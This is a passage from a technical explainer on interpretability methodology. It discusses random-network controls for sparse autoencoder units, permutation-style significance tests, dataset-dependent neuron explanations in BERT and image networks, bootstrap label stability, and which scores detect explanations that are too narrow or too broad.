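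The experiments covered one family of models and one collection of text, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that words may be unusually favourable to random networks because meaningful words are often rare, while useful chess concepts need not be.

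### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The SAE itself can also create units that are easy to describe. Its encoder calculates the activation of each unit, and its decoder turns the activations into the sum described earlier. For unit j, the encoder calculates

fⱼ = g(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where g sets most activations to zero. The encoder vector wⱼ therefore largely determines which inputs activate the unit, and the decoder vector dⱼ is the direction that the unit adds to the sum.

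Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds that had partly random vectors:

- **Frozen decoder:** every dⱼ keeps its random starting value, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** every dⱼ can change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
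- **Frozen encoder:** every wⱼ keeps its random starting value, while the decoder and the thresholds for activation learn.

Their main experiments used a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 units per SAE. To measure interpretability, they picked 200 units from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each unit from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the unit. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The paper's headline figures are 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. With the BatchTopK SAE design, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained version 0.90. These scores come from one training run per SAE.

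For a consistency claim, the SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control than the one with a soft-frozen decoder. The interpretability score depends only on which passages activate a unit, and an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder can still learn which passages its units respond to. Each unit in the frozen encoder responds to a random direction, much like the directions that Szegedy and colleagues examined. Only about 30% of these units scored above 0.7. Some of those still had sensible descriptions, so the rate of false recurrence isn't zero, but it is much lower than the headline figures suggest, where random units seem almost as interpretable as learned ones.

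The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let d₀ be a starting vector and t a feature's direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The vector 0.8d₀ + 0.6t meets the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to t. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to an arbitrary feature, but 0.6 may be enough to represent much of that feature.

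They also compared the SAEs on other measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing takes the unit that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession, from other text, and measures how accurately it identifies the concept. Causal editing tests whether changing some of the activations can make the language model state, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. For BatchTopK, the averages over three runs were:

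| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones, but no single kind of partly random SAE matches them on every measure. The paper's summary compares the trained SAEs with the frozen decoder on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and with the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Across all the models, layers and designs in the paper's appendix, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

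A high score on one of these measures may still mean little. The causal editing score, for example, averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that never changed anything would score about 0.5. One partly random SAE for the model Llama 3 8B scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance in sparse probing. Without this control, someone could have mistaken the fully trained version's score of 0.527 for a moderately good result.

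The score a language model can get without any understanding also differs between versions of the same test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the language model 14 passages per unit, ten of them random. If none of the random passages activates the unit, a model that always predicted "not active" would be right 71% of the time (10/14), compared with 50% in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. A score of 0.8 is therefore more impressive in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues also note that automatic interpretability scores have often failed to distinguish between SAE designs.

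Single channels of the residual stream provide another comparison. In *SAEBench*, sparse probing on these channels gave an accuracy of 0.65 in the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The fully trained SAEs in the table (0.72) and the frozen decoder (0.69) scored higher, while the frozen encoder (0.64) scored slightly lower. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different SAEs and training data, but it also suggests that the frozen decoder did well because its encoder had learned which inputs should activate each unit.

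Random controls measure how often a method finds something that isn't there, but Korznikov and colleagues also tested how often SAEs miss real features. They created artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, so these percentages may not apply to language models. But the test shows that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

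### What it means if a control matches

If a unit in a random network is active on every input that contains "Stark" and inactive on all others, then it detects "Stark". But this doesn't show that training produced the response or that the network uses it. The random network can't be using the unit for anything sensible, because its predictions are no good.

A trained network may use a unit even if random networks contain similar ones. Information that the current word is "Stark" helps predict the next word, so a network trained on that task is likely to use it, even though random weights would have preserved it too. Only an intervention on the trained network can show whether it uses the unit.

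A match between averages is also weak evidence about any particular unit. Heap and colleagues compared random samples of 100 units, and a trained model could have the same average score as a random one while containing some units that no random network has. A test of the Arabic-script unit would count how many units in random networks respond to Arabic script as reliably as it does. I would expect very few if the embeddings are random too, because the embeddings of different Arabic tokens would then have nothing in common.

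Similarly, if random directions match a neuron, this may be because many directions in the layer carry the same information. The neuron might still detect the feature, but there would be no reason to single it out. This matters for a claim that the network represents curves with this neuron, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the neuron's activation.

### Counting the controls that match

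*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher chooses a score, such as the number of explanations out of ten that show curves, and calculates it for the unit and for B controls. Then

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the unit) / (B + 1)

For example, suppose curves appear in nine of a unit's ten explanations, and 12 of 99 random directions score nine or ten. Then p = (1 + 12)/100 = 0.13. If the unit were no different from a random direction, it would score nine or ten about 13% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

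The formula adds 1 because the unit itself belongs to the group. If the unit were another random direction, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, ignoring ties, and would come in the top five 5% of the time. The same reasoning holds for any number of controls, which is why *Dead Salmons* recommends the test even when the researcher can run only a few. But p cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). This minimum is 0.048 with 20 controls and 0.09 with ten, so ten controls can never give a significant result at the 5% level.

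Recurrence with a p-value of 0.13 can still be useful evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example about fur, that the researcher gave the unit a 10% chance of detecting curves beforehand, and that curves recur for 90% of true curve detectors. If units that do not detect curves behave like the random directions, the rate of false recurrence is 12/99, or about 12%. The likelihood ratio is then about 7, which raises the probability that the unit detects curves from 10% to about 45%. The p-value is not the chance that the claim is false, which in this example is about 55%. These figures are uncertain because 12 matches out of 99 are compatible with a true rate of false recurrence from about 7% to 20%.

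The test is valid only if it treats the unit and the controls alike. If the researcher chose "curves" after looking at the unit's explanations, it would be unfair to count only curves in the explanations of the random directions, because a direction whose ten explanations all mentioned fur would count as a failure. The researcher should either let the reader choose the best theme for each control too, or choose the theme from some of the unit's explanations and count it only in the rest. A researcher who picked the unit from thousands because it looked unusually coherent also has to allow for that selection.

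A significant result shows only that a unit does better than the kind of control the researcher used. *Dead Salmons* illustrates this with linear probes. A linear probe is a unit that the researcher makes by fitting a weighted combination of a layer's neurons to predict a label. In every layer of the language model BERT, probes predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing would. But they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although their advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

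For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves, and random layers pass it on. Guessing is too low a baseline here, because a probe can beat it without using anything the layers learned to compute.

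Another experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the 100 controls had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. A standard deviation here measures how much random networks differ from one another. If they hardly differ, even a small improvement will be many standard deviations, so researchers should also report the improvement itself.

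For neurons, controls that use random directions or random weights take little compute because they need no training. For SAE units, each random network needs its own SAE. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours each on one graphics processor, so 20 controls would take ten days and 99 would take about seven weeks. Taking 99 units from a single random network would require only one SAE, but the units would share that network's weights and SAE. If either happened to produce many units that respond to single words, this would affect all 99 scores. The scores would show how the unit compares with units in that one network, but not how much random networks vary.

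*Dead Salmons* does not recommend its framework for exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses. A researcher can look through a layer for interesting units without running 99 controls for each, then run the controls only for the few units used to support a claim.

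## Checking whether the pattern belongs to the dataset

Researchers usually examine a unit and its controls on the same probing set, so a pattern can pass every comparison with the controls and still disappear on other inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this happened often with neurons in the language model BERT.

### One neuron, three interpretations

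BERT's last layer produces 768 numbers at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence, and each number is the activation of one neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded these activations for 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

On Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these sources would have seen a consistent pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

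To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose neurons at random and found which ten sentences in a dataset activated each one most strongly. They did the same for random directions, and made sets of ten random sentences. Two people read each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were random. A pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences to count.

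| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both readers found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The two readers agreed on a pattern far more often for the strongest sentences than for random ones, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. A single reader would have been a poor judge, because at least one of the two found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

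The patterns also changed with the source. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources, and they call the appearance of a single consistent meaning an interpretability illusion. Questions about songs are common among the Quora sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly, but this doesn't establish that its activation tracks such questions in text generally. The results also don't show what the neuron does detect, which could be several unrelated things or some property of all three groups that nobody has named.

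### Why each source has its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that each source covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A linear classifier could identify most sentences' sources from BERT's activations, so the sources occupy largely different regions of activation space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region may not resemble those furthest along it in another.

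The top-activating sentences from different datasets can activate a neuron about equally. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. Researchers should therefore report the activations along with the patterns, because a pattern may come from a dataset that barely activates the neuron.

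Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction are often close neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant and supports the explanation. But both overlaps are tiny, so I doubt they establish the paper's stronger conclusion that the patterns come primarily from such neighbourhoods.

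A few unusual inputs can also dominate the results for many units. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. Leaving out the most distant 1% or even 10% of questions did not remove the illusion, but counting how many units share each top input is still worthwhile.

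The last cause is the readers. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local features

The paper distinguishes three ways in which a network's activations can represent a feature (it calls them concepts):

- A global feature becomes more common along some direction from any starting point.
- A dataset-level feature also becomes more common along a direction, but only in the region that one dataset occupies.
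- A local feature is common in a cluster of similar inputs, but there is no direction along which it becomes steadily more common.

If a researcher claims that a unit's activation tracks a feature over all text, the feature has to be global. A top-ten list can't show that the feature is global, because all three kinds of feature can produce the same list.

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked at the whole range of activations. They took 915 tokens that were common in all four sources and divided each source into five equal groups by a neuron's activation. Then they checked whether a token's count consistently rose or fell from one group to the next. Within a single source, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-token pairs. By chance it would happen for 1.7%, since the counts rise or fall throughout in only two of the 120 possible orders of five groups.

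The count changed steadily in all four sources for only 1.9% of the pairs, so most of the trends did not carry over. For about 1.6% of the pairs, it also changed in the same direction in every source. If the trends in different sources were unrelated, the expected share would be about 0.06%, the product of their separate rates, so some global directions seem to exist. The tokens most often involved were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is". Sentence length may explain part of the result, because long sentences contain more of most common words.

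### How far the result extends

The samples were small, and with 25 sets the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from about 59% to 93%. It is also unclear how many different neurons the readers examined. The paper refers to 25 neurons, but its table divides them among the four sources as 5, 8, 6 and 6. This suggests one source per neuron, but counting patterns across sources requires several sources for each neuron. The 25 may be sets of sentences from fewer neurons.

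All the neurons came from one model, and almost all the evidence is about how its last layer responds to whole sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at two earlier layers. A unit with an activation for each token might be less affected, because a researcher can see which word activates it.

The result has influenced later advice. Oikarinen and colleagues cite it as a reason to choose the probing dataset carefully or confirm explanations on several datasets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that biased datasets can mislead even when every example is real. Repeating the experiment with other models would be more informative than further warnings.

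In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used several question datasets to look for SAE units in the language model Gemma 2 that indicated whether a question was answerable. A unit's performance on one dataset did not reliably predict its performance on another. Linear probes did better than SAE units on the kind of data used to fit them, but their performance on other data also varied a lot. This study is related to the BERT study but does not replicate it, because it tested how well units separate answerable from unanswerable questions instead of asking people what the top examples have in common.

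### One image network, two sets of labels

The same problem affects image networks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to one scene classifier twice, first with 19,733 photographs from the dataset ADE20k and then with 10,103 from Pascal. In the layer before the output, 123 neurons passed the method's 4% overlap threshold with both datasets. The two datasets produced very different labels for 60 of these neurons (49%) according to the paper's main text, or 69 (56%) according to its appendix.

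| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (overlap) | Label from Pascal (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | Runway (7%) | Airplane (19%) |
| 318 | Computer (8%) | TV (25%) |
| 239 | Pool table (7%) | Horse (17%) |
| 257 | Tent (4%) | Bus (28%) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the labels for neurons 435 and 318 as similar, which seems fair. The labels for the other two neurons are harder to reconcile. The researchers considered whether such neurons might be polysemantic, but rejected that explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both labels.

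This check could easily miss polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to every pool table and every horse, and one dataset contains 100 pool tables and two horses, all pictured at the same size. The overlap for horses is 2/102 of the combined area, or about 2%, so the neuron falls below the threshold for horses even though it responds to every one. In a dataset with two pool tables and 100 horses, it would fall below the threshold for pool tables instead.

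The two datasets do differ in this way. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room. The labels differ too. Both datasets are part of Broden, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes how Broden merges synonyms from its sources. But merging synonyms doesn't add missing labels, so a pool table that is visible but unlabeled could still count as absent.

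Directions learned from labelled examples also depended on the dataset. For each of 32 features, Ramaswamy and colleagues found the direction in each of two datasets that best separated images with the feature from images without it. Both directions separated the images well, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.08 on average. Many different directions may separate the same images, so two random halves of ADE20k might also give fairly different directions. Comparing them would be a useful baseline.

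Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing set that resembles the network's training data and suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the classifier's final layer and retrained it on the probing set to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions when trained on ADE20k and 63.7% when trained on Pascal. ADE20k therefore seems closer to the training data, though both datasets fell well short of covering everything the classifier had learned.

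### Resampling the probing set

Some of the 123 neurons might have changed labels even between two random samples of ADE20k. To measure this kind of instability, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the data as a stand-in for the population it came from:

1. They draw inputs from the probing set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some inputs appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
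2. They run the labelling method on the new set and record the unit's label.
3. They repeat this K times and count how often each label occurs.
4. They add labels to a candidate set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least a chosen number of the K runs.

Suppose 100 runs give "dog" 60 times, "fur" 25 times, "wolf" 12 times and "grass" 3 times. If the chosen number is 95, the candidate set is dog, fur and wolf, which together account for 97 runs. The set is more informative than "dog" alone because it shows that the data can't reliably separate the animal from its fur.

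Yan and colleagues applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect (2022), which doesn't need labelled images. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It scores every candidate word against every image and picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

With 100 resamples on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, Network Dissection gave more concrete and more stable labels. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and sometimes puzzling ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but also found "birding" for a neuron where Network Dissection missed it. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the position of each object in the image. Their results for other networks make this doubtful as a general explanation:

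| Network | Most frequent label's share of runs, Network Dissection | Same, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed for 90% of runs, Network Dissection | Same, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection was much the less stable of the two, although it used positions there too.

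If the most frequent label accounts for 79.2% of runs on average, two resamples of the same images give a unit different labels at most 37% of the time (1 − 0.792²). Ramaswamy and colleagues found very different labels from ADE20k and Pascal for about half of their neurons, so resampling error probably doesn't explain all of the change. This comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, and because Yan and colleagues count any change of label, even between near-synonyms.

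A stable label can still be a poor one, since a method that called every unit "object" would be perfectly stable. Changes in a label may be harmless if the alternatives mean nearly the same thing. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000, the labels for one ResNet-50 neuron included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

Resampling takes little computation because the network has to process each image only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time. With 20,000 candidate words instead of about 1,200, the resampling took longer than computing the activations, but less than six minutes.

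### How precisely a score is known

Yan and colleagues also calculate how far a score measured on the probing set can be from its true value. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit is active exactly when the feature is present, the margin is

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

where M is the number of candidate labels, n is the number of inputs and δ is the accepted chance that the margin fails for any label. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, ln(40,000) is about 10.6, and the margin is √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy of every label is therefore within 0.023 of its true accuracy.

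The label with the highest measured accuracy may not be the best. Its score could be 0.023 too high and the best label's score 0.023 too low, so its true accuracy could be up to 0.046 below the best label's.

The margin would be 0.014 for a single label chosen in advance, and allowing 1,000 candidates increases it by only about 70%. The larger margin accounts for choosing among the labels on a fixed list, but not for a researcher making up a new label after seeing the results.

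Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the unit is active and the feature is present, divided by the number where at least one is true (the union). Inputs where neither is true don't count, so the size of the union replaces n in the formula. If the union contains 700 of the 10,000 inputs, the margin is √(10.6/1,400) ≈ 0.087, almost four times the margin for accuracy. A measured IoU of 0.10 is then compatible with a true value from 0.01 to 0.19. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require a union of about 53,000 inputs.

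The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any true score. For an IoU near 0.10, an ordinary approximation gives a margin about half as large, but that is still larger than Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Network Dissection counts pixels instead of inputs, but pixels in the same photograph are not independent, so a million pixels can't replace a million inputs in the formula.

The paper's table has a small error. It defines the terms in the IoU formula's union as shares of the probing set, but the formula needs counts, as the appendix makes clear. Using the share, 0.07, would give a margin of 8.7 for a score that can't exceed 1.

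### What the candidate set guarantees

A theorem in the paper gives a minimum probability that the candidate set contains the best label. It assumes that the best label is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other label's by at least Δ, which is unknown in practice. The minimum depends on p, an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks the wrong label. When labels are scored by accuracy, with 1,000 labels and 10,000 inputs, p is 0.05 if Δ is 0.046.

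In the version of December 2025, the main text and the appendix give different formulas. If k of the K runs gave a label in the candidate set, the main text puts the minimum probability at

Σ C(K, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the K runs. The appendix swaps p and 1 − p. With K = 100, k = 95 and p = 0.05, the main text's formula gives 0.44 and the appendix's gives practically zero.

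If the best label is not in the candidate set, then all k runs that gave a label in the set were wrong. The probability that the set contains the best label is therefore at least the probability that fewer than k runs were wrong. If the runs were independent, this probability would be the main text's sum continued up to i = k − 1. In the example, the sum should run to 94 instead of 4, which makes it practically 1. So for independent runs, the main text's formula is valid when k is more than half of K, but far too cautious. The appendix adds up the wrong end of the distribution.

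Even the corrected formula is unreliable, because it assumes the runs are independent when all the resamples come from one probing set. If each run had a 50% chance of being wrong, the formula would still give a near-100% chance that the candidate set includes the best label, since 95 wrong runs out of 100 would be as unlikely as 95 heads in 100 coin tosses. But if the probing set happens to favour the wrong label, most of the runs can be wrong together. If this happens with 5% of probing sets, the candidate set could miss the best label about 5% of the time, and more resamples would not help.

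The proof also takes p from the bound for inputs drawn directly from the population, whereas each resample is drawn from the probing set. The counts still describe well how much the label varies between resamples, but they don't guarantee that the candidate set contains the best label.

### Why this takes a second dataset

The difference between a score measured on a probing set and the score on all the inputs that a claim covers has two parts:

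measured score − score on all inputs = (measured score − score on the source) + (score on the source − score on all inputs)

Results from a probing set drawn from one source, such as all questions on Quora, are subject to sampling error and to bias from using only that source. Sampling error shrinks as the probing set grows, and the researcher can estimate its size by resampling. The bias stays the same however many inputs the researcher takes from the source, and resampling can't reveal it.

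Resampling only repeats or omits photographs from the probing set, so if dogs and grass always appear together in that set, they also appear together in every resample. A few new photographs of dogs indoors and empty lawns could show whether the unit detects dogs or grass, which no number of resamples could do.

Resampling is even less informative for explanations based on the top ten inputs. Each input has about a 63% chance of appearing in a resample, so the ten strongest distinct inputs usually come from roughly the top 16 of the original set. If those 16 Quora questions are all about songs, the resampled top tens will be too. The pattern for neuron 221 could therefore have been stable under resampling, and only inputs from another source would have shown that it belonged to the dataset.

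The second dataset has to differ from the first in ways that could affect the pattern. Two random halves of Quora differ only by chance, and two question websites might share the same quoting conventions. The linear classifier that Bolukbasi and colleagues used is a convenient check. If it can't distinguish two datasets from the layer's activations, they probably cover much the same inputs, as represented in that layer.

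The dataset used for the check also needs enough examples of the feature. Based on the shares that Ramaswamy and colleagues report, Pascal has about 1,200 photographs of dogs and ADE20k has about 100. With 1,000 candidate labels, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.07 in Pascal and 0.23 in ADE20k for the share of dog photographs that activate a unit. A dog label could therefore disappear in ADE20k simply because the dataset has too few dogs.

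The researcher should apply the same counting rule to both datasets and resample each one separately. If the label changes much more often between the datasets than between resamples of either, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Combining the datasets before finding the top inputs is much less reliable, because one dataset could supply the whole top ten and hide the pattern in the other.

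If the patterns differ, the next step is to look for the original feature in the new dataset, which for neuron 221 means Wikipedia sentences about the meaning of songs. If these sentences activate the neuron strongly, but less than sentences that begin with dates, the neuron may respond to both. If they hardly activate it, the song pattern probably depended on something else about the Quora questions, such as their nested quotation marks.

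## Testing the explanation on inputs it did not come from

Searching Wikipedia for sentences about songs is one example of a more general test. The researcher writes the explanation down, uses it to predict the unit's activation on held-out inputs, and compares the predictions with the actual activations. The explanation "questions about the meaning of a song" could be wrong because the unit is inactive on many such questions, or because it is active on a lot of other text.

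The explanation has to be precise enough for someone who has never seen the unit to decide whether an input fits it. That person, or a language model, should decide without knowing the activations. The researcher should also set the threshold for counting the unit as active beforehand, since it can change the result a lot, as it did for the central-reservation neuron.

Some inputs can easily end up in both the explanation set and the test set by accident. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined delphi, a popular program for explaining SAE units. Delphi resets its random number generator to the same seed before drawing each set of examples. As a result, the language model that wrote an explanation had already been given 10 of the 50 test examples for each unit.

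### Why strongly activating inputs are not enough

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 held-out inputs and an explanation that names one feature:

| | Feature present | Feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Unit inactive | 1,550 | 7,950 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The feature is present in 90% of the inputs that activate the unit (450/500), but only 22.5% of the inputs with the feature activate the unit (450/2,000). Someone who looked only at the activating inputs would therefore think the explanation was nearly perfect. The IoU, which reflects both kinds of error, is 0.22 (450/2,050).

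The explanation has some value, because the unit is active on 22.5% of inputs with the feature and only 0.6% of those without it. The feature seems to be almost necessary for activating the unit, but far from sufficient. Comparing the 450 inputs with the feature that activate the unit with the 1,550 that don't might suggest a narrower explanation, such as "dogs with floppy ears" instead of "dogs". The researcher would then need new held-out inputs, because the old ones helped to form the new explanation.

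Plain accuracy is misleading here, as it was in *SAEBench*. The explanation is right for 84% of the inputs, but always predicting "inactive" would be right for 95%.

Many researchers still look only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, GPT-4o both describes and scores each SAE unit from such passages.

### Which scores notice a wrong explanation

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all the tests in 19 studies compare two lists, although the tests look very different. One list gives the unit's activation for each input, and the other gives whether the feature is present in each input, or how likely it is to be. The tests differ in the formula used to compare the lists, in who or what judges whether the feature is present, in whether they compare whole inputs or single pixels and tokens, and in the probing set.

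Their six animal pictures, where the unit activates only on the dogs and the cat, show how much the formula matters:

| Explanation | Share of active inputs that fit | Share of fitting inputs that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share can't separate "pet" from "animal", and the second can't separate it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only the IoU is higher for "pet" than for any of the others.

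The usual names for these shares are confusing. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first "recall" and the second "precision" because they treat the activation as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. Researchers who treat the unit as a classifier for the feature swap the names. A reported recall of 0.9 could therefore describe either share, so it is safer to state what the number counts.

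To test the formulas themselves, Oikarinen and colleagues started from correct explanations and damaged the list that records where the feature is present:

- In the missing-labels test, they deleted about half of the feature's labels at random, which makes the explanation too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they added labels to random inputs until the feature had about twice as many, which makes the explanation too broad.

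A good score should fall both times. They required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched their feature perfectly. These are some of the results for real units:

| Score | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Same, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0% |
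| Share of fitting inputs that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

AUC is the probability that an active input fits the explanation better than an inactive one, with ties counting as half. Only five of the 18 scores passed every test: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.

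Most of the failures happen because many units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the tokens in Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text in the earlier example. If an explanation also fits an equal number of other tokens, its IoU is 0.5, but its AUC is 0.9993 because the extra tokens are a small part of the inactive ones. For units active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except the first share passed the extra-labels test.

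When a real label is too broad, the extra things it covers are usually related, not random. But the results were almost the same when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. They consider the tests a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both tests, but it changes a lot if a constant is added to a unit's activations, so correlation is safer.

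They also tested the scores on units with a known function, mostly outputs for particular classes. They scored every pairing of a unit with an explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked first, from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation did best, at 0.877. The share of active inputs that fit the explanation reached only 0.672. The share of fitting inputs that are active reached 0.804, just below IoU (0.814), even though it had failed the missing-labels test. A score can therefore be good at picking the right label from a list without showing whether that label is too narrow.

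### Adding a few random inputs

Judging thousands of inputs for every unit can take a lot of work, so researchers often use only some strongly activating inputs and an equal number of random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of units when they used all the inputs, but for only 60.3% with this selection. On units with a known function, correlation's result dropped from 0.877 to 0.661.

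The example with 10,000 inputs shows why. If we treat the activation as either on or off, its correlation with the feature is 0.40 over all the inputs. In a sample of 25 active inputs and 25 random ones, about 22 or 23 of the active inputs have the feature but only about five of the random ones do, and the correlation is about 0.74. The 1,550 inputs that count against the explanation make up 16% of all the inputs but only about 8% of the sample, while the share of inputs that support it rises from under 5% to almost half.

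A researcher can correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose that 90 of 100 randomly chosen active inputs have the feature, and 16 of 100 inactive ones do. Active inputs are 5% of all inputs, so active inputs with the feature make up 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of the total, and inactive inputs with the feature make up 0.95 × 0.16 = 15.2%. The estimated share of inputs with the feature that activate the unit is then 4.5/(4.5 + 15.2), or 23%, close to the true 22.5%.

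This works less well for rare features. If only one inactive input in a thousand has the feature, a sample of 100 will usually contain none. The researcher then has to search for inputs with the feature, whether or not they activate the unit. The estimates also have the sampling error described in the previous section.

### Language models that predict activations

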